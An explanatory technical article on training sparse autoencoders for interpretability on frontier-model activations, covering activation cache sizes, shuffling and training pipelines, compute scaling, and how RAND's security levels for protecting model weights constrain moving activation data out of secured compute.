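# Training sparse autoencoders on frontier-model activations inside secured compute

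## Sparse autoencoders, activation caches and secured compute

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the larger network computes on its way to an answer. The autoencoder breaks them into parts, and researchers hope to work out what some of those parts represent. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

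Training a sparse autoencoder takes billions of those lists, which researchers often save first in an activation cache. With a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, the lists are produced on the same machines that hold the model, and a developer worried about theft tightly restricts access to those machines. The interpretability team then has to do data-heavy work in an environment designed to let very little data out. It is less settled whether the lists need as much protection as the model.

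### Weights, activations and sites

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, treats them as the most important asset to protect. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three words make about four tokens on average.

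An activation is the vector that a model computes at one place in the network for one token. Unlike weights, activations change with every text, so there is no natural limit to how many a developer can record.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through every layer. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, and notes that any single layer usually contributes only a small fraction of it.

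A site is the place in a model where researchers record activations. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used three sites in each layer of the smaller Gemma 2 models: the output of the attention heads (the part that moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP (the part that processes each token on its own), and the residual stream after both. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used only one site in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold the interesting abstract concepts.

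### The sparse autoencoder

Interpreting an activation one number at a time works badly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the current methods to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, so long as each feature is rarely active. Older techniques such as principal component analysis can find at most one direction per dimension, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a much larger set of directions, called its dictionary.

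It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a vector of $n$ numbers, into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $M$ strengths, nearly all of them zero:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder adds up the dictionary's directions in those strengths to get an approximation of the original:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

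Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction. A latent is one such entry together with its strength on a given token. Training adjusts both matrices $W$ and both bias vectors $\mathbf{b}$ to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the real one. $S$ is a penalty for using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Lieberum and colleagues count the active latents (the L0 penalty). Templeton and colleagues add up the latents' strengths (the L1 penalty), each multiplied by the length of that latent's direction in the decoder. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

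The function $\sigma$ is where the common variants differ:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone, so the penalty has to do the work of keeping latents off.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values for each token and sets all others to zero.
- JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training learns separately for each latent, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

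A small example shows the trade-off between the two terms of the loss, reconstruction error and sparsity. Suppose an activation is $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4.1, 2)$ and the dictionary has four directions: $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $q = (0, 0, 1)$, $r = (1, 0, 0)$ and $s = (0, 1, 0)$. If the encoder gives $p$ a strength of 5, $q$ a strength of 2 and the other two a strength of 0, and the decoder's bias is zero, the reconstruction is $5p + 2q = (3, 4, 2)$. This is off by 0.1 in the second coordinate, a squared error of 0.01. The combination $3r + 4.1s + 2q$ reconstructs the activation exactly but uses three latents. If each active latent adds a penalty of 0.05, the approximate version has a loss of 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 and the exact one a loss of 0.15, so training favours the approximate version.

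Real dictionaries are far more lopsided than this. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues replaced the real vectors inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A cache holds the recorded vectors themselves, with no loss beyond rounding. It therefore includes whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild, and a thief would learn more from it than from the finished sparse autoencoder.

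A close relative, the transcoder, learns to predict a component's output from its input, so researchers have to record both.

### From text to dictionary

With a cache, the work runs in four steps. The details here are from Gemma Scope.

1. Run the model over a large body of text. Lieberum and colleagues drew theirs from the same distribution as the pretraining text of the first Gemma models.
2. Record the activation at each chosen site for every token, leaving out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text or pad it to length.
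3. Shuffle. Neighbouring tokens come from the same passage, and a batch full of them would give a skewed picture of the whole. Lieberum and colleagues mixed their activations in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would add little, though they did not check.
4. Train the dictionary on the shuffled vectors, 4,096 at a time in this case, over 4 to 16 billion tokens for each sparse autoencoder.

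Only running the model requires its weights. The activations must be recorded on the same machines because they exist only while the model runs. The recorded files contain no weights, though, and shuffling the activations and training the autoencoder require only those files. In principle, a developer could run the model and record its activations in a guarded facility, then do the shuffling and training on an ordinary cluster.

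A team that skips the cache and feeds activations straight to the trainer has to keep the model loaded throughout training. Testing a finished dictionary can also require the model's weights. The main quality measure in Gemma Scope is how much worse the language model predicts text when the rebuilt vectors replace the real ones, and measuring that requires running the model.

One round of recording activations may not be enough. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the latents a dictionary learns depend on the text behind the activations. Dictionaries trained on pretraining text generally lack good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have them. A developer who had cached only activations from pretraining text would therefore need a new cache to study refusals. The cache for Gemma Scope took up about 20 pebibytes, even though the project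 used models of modest size.

### Secured compute

Secured compute means machines whose users, software and outgoing traffic the developer restricts to protect model weights. Of the public scales for secured compute used here, the one in RAND's report is the most detailed. It has five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

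| Level | Attacker | Examples of how it protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted attacks | Best-effort encryption; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights on servers only, with controls on stray copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff, outside an isolated network |
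| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | A hardware cap on everything that leaves the machines, for example 5 per cent of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network that at most 50 GB a month may leave, or a tamper-proof device that never releases the weights |

The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The upper rows are therefore informed proposals, and RAND says they are not a compliance standard.

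From SL3 upwards, much of the protection comes from limiting how much data can leave. Frontier weights fill terabytes, so stealing them through a narrow channel would take a very long time. RAND gives three ways of arranging this at SL3. A developer can limit people to services that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns only tokens or their scores. It can let researchers run any code next to the weights but cap the output, for instance at less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. Or it can put the weights on an isolated network, where engineers may work freely and extract as much as they want, provided that no connection, memory stick or other device carries data out of the room.

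The 5 per cent cap at SL4 covers every connection between the protected machines and the outside, while the 1 per cent cap at SL3 governs only one kind of access. The higher percentage therefore doesn't necessarily make the SL4 cap looser.

Interpretability research fits the narrow versions badly. An ordinary user wants a few paragraphs of text, and one of RAND's example output caps, 400 kilobytes an hour, is enough for a short novel. By the figures in Gemma Scope, a single activation from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes up about 14 kilobytes, so the same cap would allow fewer than thirty activations an hour, and training a sparse autoencoder requires billions. The certified services do not help much either. Perhaps the closest to recording activations is a fine-tuning service RAND suggests, which accepts input vectors and returns the results of the model's final layer to trusted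 researchers, but sparse autoencoder work usually needs activations from earlier layers.

RAND makes no exception for interpretability. Under SL3, it warns that popular software for debugging and interpretability research satisfies none of the three arrangements, because it gives full access to the weights. Under SL5, it expects the types of interpretability research that need the weights directly to take place inside the completely isolated network. Researchers doing this work would therefore have to go inside the network, where places are limited. At SL3, RAND would allow up to 50 people into an isolated network with direct access to the weights.

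The higher security levels also restrict software. SL4 calls for confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing. RAND would let the code inside it release only the model's response, so a program that writes out middle-layer activations would break that rule. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running models with fixed software and limited connectivity, and acknowledges that these constraints limit the facility's uses. Researchers who change their recording code every week would find it hard to work there.

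RAND's experts argued heatedly over output caps. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The caps may well cause little disruption for someone who only needs text, but they effectively prohibit taking an activation cache out of the building.

### Two questions about the cache

All this would matter less if the cache could leave the secured machines, which depends on whether it needs the same protection as the weights. If it does, storage, shuffling and training all have to happen on those machines, which are expensive and awkward to use. If a lower level of protection is enough, the developer can keep the model inside and send the cached activations through a separately guarded, higher-bandwidth channel to machines with fewer restrictions.

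An activation cache is a set of files, like the weights, so a developer can easily isolate it with whatever security controls it chooses, but it is harder to decide how strict those controls should be. Technical know-how is more difficult to isolate because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level approach to this kind of know-how.

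A thief might also be able to use the cache for distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In output distillation, the student learns from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. In hidden-state distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's activations, which the cache already contains. RAND lists distillation as a way to steal a model, but it considers an attacker who sends the model many queries, and its SL3 countermeasure is to detect and block those queries. A thief who already had the cache would not need to query the model, so this countermeasure would not stop them.

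The two questions are only loosely linked. If someone could distil a good copy of a frontier model from a cache, that alone would be a strong reason to guard the cache like the weights. But the cache might need heavy protection even if this were impossible, because someone might use it to calculate part of the weights or recover confidential text that the model processed. No one appears to have published an experiment on distilling a frontier model from a stolen cache, so any answer has to draw on smaller experiments, mathematics and calculations of file sizes.

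## Reported training runs: how much activation data is stored and how it is handled

The size of an activation cache is the number of tokens recorded multiplied by the number of recording sites, the length of each vector, and the number of bytes used to store each value. Larger models have longer vectors, but vector length grows far more slowly than parameter count, so a cache from a trillion-parameter model can be smaller than one from a model a hundredth of its size.

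A cache of activations is much larger than the text it comes from. A token of text takes up two bytes, as Yeung notes in *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), while its activation can take up several kilobytes. Eight billion tokens of text would fit on a memory stick, but the activations that Lieberum and colleagues recorded for that many tokens at a single site in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes (TiB), or 110 terabytes (TB).

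### Published sizes

Anthropic's first large activation cache came from a tiny one-layer transformer whose MLP produces 512 numbers for each token. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues ran this model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and sampled 250 tokens from each. Training used just over 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion vectors. A later Anthropic post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), puts the interpretability team's training data from that period at 100 billion vectors of 1 kilobyte each, or 100 TB. The vector size matches, since 512 numbers at 16 bits each take up 1,024 bytes, but 10 billion such vectors come to only 10 TB. Perhaps the team had several datasets on disk and the paper describes one of them.

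Gemma Scope took up far more space because it covered nearly every part of the smaller Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in 32 bits and recorded three sites in each of the 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter model. At 100 TiB per site, the 126 sites take up about 12 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each). The 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model bring the total to about 17 PiB. The rest of the 20 PiB was used for some longer runs of 16 billion tokens, a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model and a generous reserve of extra tokens.

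Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor project, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives a figure of about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much. Google DeepMind calls this "data", so it may include things other than activations, and the accompanying technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives no storage figure. Activations probably still account for most of the total. The new project covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, while the old one covered only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model. The new project also included transcoders for every layer, which added the input to each MLP as a fourth activation site.

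The figure for a trillion-parameter model is much smaller. The interpretability company Goodfire recorded activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, reports that the data took up about 33 TB after compression. That is 11 kilobytes per token, compared with 14 for Gemma 2 9B, probably because Goodfire used fewer bytes per number, although it does not give the precision.

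Storing activations from every layer takes a lot of space, even for a small model. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, which use the inputs of earlier layers to predict the MLP outputs of later ones and therefore need activations from all of them. For Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, a cache of only 300 million tokens took up about 20 TB, which compression reduced to around 4 TB. Both totals must be rough, because the best compression ratio reported in the paper is 3.6, which would leave between 5 and 6 TB.

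| Model | Sites | Tokens | Precision | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model | 1 | 10 billion in the paper (8 billion used); 100 billion in the later post | 1 KB per vector, which fits 16-bit | 100 TB (later post) | Bricken and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 8 billion | 32-bit | About 100 TiB | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 204 | 8 billion | 32-bit | About 17 PiB | Lieberum and colleagues |
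| All of Gemma Scope | About 210 | 4 to 16 billion | 32-bit | About 20 PiB | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, five sizes | Several in every layer | – | – | About 110 PB of "data" | Google DeepMind |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 | 3 billion | Not given; compressed | About 33 TB | Goodfire |
| Llama 3.2 1B | All 16 layers | 300 million | 8-bit, compressed | About 4 TB (20 TB before) | Draye and colleagues |

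The best-known runs on proprietary models are missing from the table. OpenAI does not appear to have published a cache size for the GPT-4 dictionaries of Gao and colleagues, nor does Anthropic for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues. The same seems to be true of some runs on large open models. *Under the hood of a reasoning model* describes Goodfire's two sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud has released Qwen-Scope, 14 sets of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models, and reports training on 0.5 billion tokens, an eighth as many as in the smallest Gemma Scope run.

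Some experiments on large models don't need a cache of this kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports training sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 70B on 5 million activations of 8,192 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, these would take up about 82 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Five million activations may be enough to compare training methods, but a dictionary meant to cover most of what a model represents needs far more.

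### Recording the activations

Recording activations (also called harvesting) takes a few lines of code in a small model. With Kimi K2 Thinking, speed was the first problem, because recording 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens a second would take about a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, an open-source inference server that runs large models quickly by processing many requests together. The modified server could record 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten such machines could finish in six hours.

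Some of this speed comes from not generating text during recording. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but generates new text one token at a time. Goodfire prepared the texts in advance, including some that the model itself had generated.

The next problem was getting the vectors off the GPU without making the model wait for the disk. Goodfire's solution works like this:

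1. The GPU copies the activations into a buffer set aside in its own memory. This is fast because the data stays on the GPU.
2. The program adds a short note to a queue in the computer's main memory. The note gives the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to and a signal for when the copy is complete.
3. A separate process waits for that signal and then moves the activations to a reserved area of main memory.
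4. Another process sorts, labels and compresses them and writes them to disk.

The model can start on the next batch after the first two steps, while the slower transfers continue in the background. At 11 kilobytes per token, each machine writes about 150 megabytes a second.

Kimi K2 Thinking is too large for one GPU, so eight GPUs each hold a slice of the weights and compute part of every layer. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the MLP added its output, when the GPUs had already combined their results. Recording at an arbitrary point would have produced eight fragments to piece together.

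The last step also has to recover which token, text and position each activation came from. To keep the GPUs busy, SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into chunks that it processes separately. Goodfire's software separates the texts again, works out each token's original position and saves the activations with a text identifier, token position and chunk number. All of this is custom code running next to the weights, so a facility that allows only certified software would have to certify it first.

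Researchers need provenance because they can tell little about a latent until they see the text that activates it. Anthropic describes collecting these examples for millions of latents from a dataset of 100 million tokens. It divides the dataset and the latents among many jobs, which find the tokens that activate each latent most strongly, plus ten times as many random tokens that also activate it. It then combines the results across the dataset. To display an example, Anthropic must also calculate how strongly the latent responds to the surrounding tokens. The first version of this step was slow because the examples are scattered across the dataset, so each job searched through data it did not need. A later version makes one more pass through the dataset and copies the activations needed for each group of latents into a separate file.

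The cache therefore remains useful after training, and a team needs at least some activations whose neighbours it can still find. Anthropic stored its activations for this work in S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. Anthropic does not name the model, but the one-layer model's largest dictionary had only about 131,000 latents, so "millions" suggests a larger model, probably Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Shuffling

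Shuffling separates each activation from its context, which matters for both security and training. It is easy when the data fits in memory, but Anthropic's data soon became too large. Anthropic first split the shuffle into $K$ jobs, each of which produced $1/K$ of the shuffled output, but every job had to read the whole dataset to find its share. If each job could hold 100 GB, shuffling a 100 TB cache would take 1,000 jobs, which together would read 100 petabytes. Anthropic recalls that the shuffle took hours at first and later days.

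Its replacement works in several passes. In Anthropic's example, each job can hold 100 GB in memory and writes 100 files of 1 GB. For a cache of 100 TB, this works out as follows:

1. A thousand jobs each read a different 100 GB, shuffle it and write it out as 100 files.
2. The first file from every job goes into one pile, the second into another, and so on. This makes 100 piles of 1 TB, each with data from the whole cache, but they are still too large for memory.
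3. Ten jobs treat each pile in the same way, which splits it into 100 smaller piles of 10 GB.
4. These fit in memory, so a single job can shuffle each one and write the final result.

Every job now reads only its own part, so the three passes read 300 TB in total. Each extra pass lets the method handle 100 times as much data. Three passes are enough for 1 petabyte and four for 100 petabytes, which is slightly less than the figure for Gemma Scope 2. Each pass writes a new copy of the data, so a facility needs disk space for about two caches unless it deletes the old files as it goes.

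Lieberum and colleagues avoided most of the work of a full shuffle by mixing activations in buckets of a million, which take up only 14 GB for Gemma 2 9B, but this mixes them much less thoroughly. If the texts are about a thousand tokens long, each bucket contains about a thousand texts, and a batch of 4,096 activations has around four from each. In a full shuffle of the 10 billion vectors described by Bricken and colleagues, a batch of 8,192 would contain on average less than one pair from the same passage. McDougall and colleagues kept the bucket method for Gemma Scope 2, which suggests that the weaker mixing caused no obvious trouble.

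### Reading the cache during training

Each training step of a sparse autoencoder is short, so the next batch has to arrive quickly. Lieberum and colleagues found that one sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB of data a second to avoid waiting for the disk. Their timings are consistent with this. Training on a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, which comes to 1.2 GiB a second at 14 kilobytes per activation. At that speed, reading the 100 TiB of activations for one site takes about a day.

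Gemma Scope includes more than 2,000 sparse autoencoders for about 210 sites, or around ten per site, many of them differing only in how sparse they are. Ten training jobs reading the same files separately would need more than 10 GiB a second. The team therefore put servers between the disks and the trainers, so that one read from disk could supply all the trainers for a site. Several servers shared each site's data, each handling one continuous stretch of it. A server kept batches in memory, sent them to any trainer that requested them and replaced the oldest with new ones from disk.

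Trainers run at different speeds, especially when some crash or have larger dictionaries. Each one kept a list of the batches it had processed, and if it fell behind, the servers could reread the data and supply what it had missed. As a result, different trainers did not always get the same data in the same order, but Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth it.

Even one trainer outside the secured machines would need a connection of about 9 gigabits a second for a full day to read the cache over a network. With shared servers outside, a developer could send the data across once for every trainer to use.

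### Storing or regenerating

A developer could avoid the cache by running the model again whenever it trains a dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general but noted that the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. They did not publish the prices behind the calculation.

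Goodfire's run allows a rough check. Ten machines with eight GPUs each, running for six hours, use 480 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $2 and cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, regenerating the activations would cost about $1,000, while keeping 33 TB for 100 days would cost about $2,200. At these prices the tenfold advantage disappears, although the cache would still pay for itself the third time someone reused it. On the developer's own hard disks, at perhaps a tenth of the cloud price, storage would be cheaper from the first reuse. The case for storage may well be sound for a company with Google's disks, but it doesn't hold in general.

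A trainer can also use activations faster than a large model produces them. The Gemma Scope trainer in the timing above processes about 91,000 activations a second, while a machine running Kimi K2 Thinking produces 14,000. Keeping one trainer of that speed busy would take six or seven such machines, with more than 50 GPUs in total. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different hardware and vectors of different lengths. Still, with a cache, the expensive machines can be used to generate the activations once and then be freed for other work.

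Lieberum and colleagues favour regenerating activations rather than storing them when disk space is strictly limited, disks are too slow, or the exact training settings are known in advance. In the last case, a developer could presumably train every dictionary during a single run of the model and would have no reason to keep the activations. They, however, wanted to vary sparsity separately from other settings and retrain dictionaries at will.

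Draye and colleagues also found that reading activations from a cache was faster than recomputing them, and that enough reuse makes up for the time spent writing the cache. The amount of reuse needed depends on how many machines write the cache in parallel. But they recommend computing activations on the fly for quick experiments with architectures and settings, whereas Lieberum and colleagues preferred a cache for these. Both can be right, because a cache saves time only when successive experiments use the same text and sites.

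Secured compute could change the balance between storing activations and regenerating them. If the secured system is short of disk space or fast storage, the first two exceptions apply. Regeneration would also leave no large cache for a thief to copy, but it would tie up the scarce machines certified to hold the model.

### Smaller caches

Developers can also shrink the cache by using fewer bytes for each activation or by recording fewer activations. The recent evidence on both methods comes entirely from models far below frontier size.

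Yeung tested the first approach on two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. He trained one sparse autoencoder on a 32-bit cache and another on a compressed copy, then counted how many latents in the first had a close match in the second. With 16-bit numbers, 60.6 per cent of the GPT-2 latents had a match. Training was so sensitive that even altering one number in a million by the smallest possible amount reduced the share to 70.5 per cent, and changing only the random seed reduced it to 23 per cent. Yeung therefore expects an acceptable compression method to at least beat the result for a new seed.

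Simple 4-bit compression failed this test, with only 15.6 per cent of latents matching. A few positions in the vectors have much larger values than the rest, and a scale wide enough for them is too coarse for the others. Adjusting each position to a common range before rounding raised the share to 38 per cent with files of the same size. Across the acceptable methods, the share of matching latents fell from 60.6 to 37.6 per cent while reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, barely changed, so a team that checked only reconstruction error would miss the drop. The 8-bit method of Draye and colleagues, which uses one scale for a whole layer, introduces an error of 12.5 per cent, perhaps for a similar reason.

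Storing activations in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut the 100 TiB for one site of Gemma 2 9B to about 13 TiB. Yeung's longest run covered 328 million tokens, counting repeats, compared with billions in Gemma Scope, so nobody knows whether the result holds at that scale. If the model itself computes in 16 bits, though, a developer can halve a 32-bit cache by storing it in the model's own 16-bit format, without losing any information.

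The other approach is to record fewer activations and train on them several times. Bricken and colleagues advised against repeating data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested this by keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying the number of distinct activations. Most of its experiments used one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Very small caches gave poor results. With 128 million training examples, an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents explained 58 per cent of the variance when it was trained on 1 million repeated activations, compared with 64 per cent when every activation was new. But the benefit of new activations soon levelled off. With 1.28 billion training examples, an autoencoder of the same size came within half a percentage point of the best result using only 20 million distinct activations, one sixty-fourth of the number needed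 without repetition.

Koriagin and colleagues describe the declining value of repetition with an effective number of activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct activations, $R$ is how often training repeats each one after its first use, and $R^*$ is a constant fitted to the experiments. A repeated activation is worth nearly as much as a new one when $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, but further repeats add almost nothing when $R$ is much larger, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ levels off at $U(1 + R^*)$. In the fitted version, $R^*$ falls by about 30 per cent each time the dictionary doubles in size, so larger dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

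Training repeatedly on the same cache also cannot teach the autoencoder a feature that is absent from it. If a feature occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from $U$ activations is $(1-p)^U$. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would be missing from a cache of 40 million about two times in three. In 8 billion tokens it would occur about 80 times. Missing such a rare feature would hardly change variance explained, because it contributes so little to the total, but a safety team might be looking for something just as rare.

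The savings may also be smallest for the large dictionaries that frontier developers want most. In the longest runs by Koriagin and colleagues, the number of distinct activations needed grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, at about 1,200 to 2,400 per latent. At that rate, a dictionary with 34 million latents, the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would need 40 to 80 billion distinct activations, several times more than any run in Gemma Scope used. Koriagin and colleagues tested dictionaries only up to about 131,000 latents, so the trend may well not hold at 34 million.

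## Reported training runs: the compute and memory needed to train the dictionary

A larger dictionary needs more activations and more arithmetic to train. The encoder compares each activation with every latent, including the vast majority that are inactive, and each comparison takes longer if the activation contains more numbers. Training compute is therefore roughly proportional to the number of latents times the activation width times the number of tokens.

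### How the cost adds up

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Comparing an activation of $n$ numbers with $M$ latents takes $nM$ multiplications and about as many additions, or $2nM$ FLOP. A simple training program does this amount of work six times for every token:

1. The encoder computes the strengths of all the latents.
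2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from them.
3. The program works out how to adjust the decoder's weights.
4. It passes the error back through the decoder to the strengths.
5. It works out how to adjust the encoder's weights.
6. It passes the error back through the encoder to a bias that many designs subtract from the activation at the start.

For $T$ tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 12\,nMT$$

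The Gemma Scope timing of 45 milliseconds per batch agrees with this formula. Lieberum and colleagues used eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, each rated at about 123 trillion FLOP a second. The formula gives $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per batch, which implies that the chips ran at 52 per cent of their rated speed. Gemma Scope reports 50.8 per cent.

Most of this work is unnecessary because nearly all the strengths being multiplied are zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI avoided it with GPU routines called sparse kernels, which handle only the active latents when rebuilding the activation, passing back the error and adjusting the weights. For the starting bias, OpenAI added up the errors from a whole batch before passing them through the encoder, which makes the compute per token negligible. Only the encoder's forward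 pass still needs the full computation, because finding the active latents requires computing them all. That leaves one multiplication out of six, so compute falls by at most a factor of six.

### Dead latents

Besides the dictionary with 34 million latents, Templeton and colleagues trained two smaller ones on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million and 4 million latents. All three explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, but many latents in the two largest were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens. Dead latents need as much computation as live ones in the encoder's first pass, but researchers learn nothing from them.

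| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live latents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Templeton and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Templeton and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | About 15 million | Gao and colleagues |

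The largest Sonnet dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has more live latents than the largest Sonnet dictionary despite being half the size.

A latent dies when its direction drifts away from anything the model represents, because it then stops being active and training corrects only active latents. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this share by starting each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and by adding a second loss that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones leave out. The second loss increases compute by about 10 per cent, which is worthwhile if more than half the dictionary would otherwise be wasted.

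A live latent may still be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues say many of the GPT-4 latents respond to more than one thing, though they hope better methods and larger runs will fix this.

### How long to train

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large dictionary briefly or a small one for longer. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and recorded the lowest loss for each compute budget. The loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion. As the budget grew, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used this trend to choose the length of the run with 34 million latents. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell as the budget grew, and they extrapolated it too. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude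 3 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can work out how much compute the run used.

Gao and colleagues think that the lowest loss is the wrong target. Researchers want the latents themselves, they argue, and a larger dictionary can reach a low reconstruction error more easily without necessarily having better latents. They therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this required grew roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.65:

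$$T \propto M^{0.65}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C \propto M \times M^{0.65} = M^{1.65}$$

Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute. A dictionary 16 times as large takes nearly 100 times as much compute.

The trend cannot continue forever because, as Gao and colleagues point out, if tokens keep growing more slowly than latents, each latent will eventually have too few examples to learn from. In later experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, the data requirement grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, which may be where the trend is heading. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per latent, and its error was still falling when they ran out of compute.

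More compute also brings diminishing returns. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Gao and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the lowest error that a given amount of compute can achieve:

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here $C$ is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and $L$ is the share of variance that the dictionary fails to explain. A hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute gives an $L$ of about 0.24. A hundred times as much compute would reduce it to about 0.19, and by this formula no amount would bring it below 0.09. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining unexplained variance may be noise with no structure for a dictionary to learn.

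Across a series of language models built like GPT-4, autoencoders trained on the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error with the same number of latents active. This matters more for a frontier developer than the larger models' wider activations do, because each added latent increases the compute needed to process a token and usually means training on more tokens.

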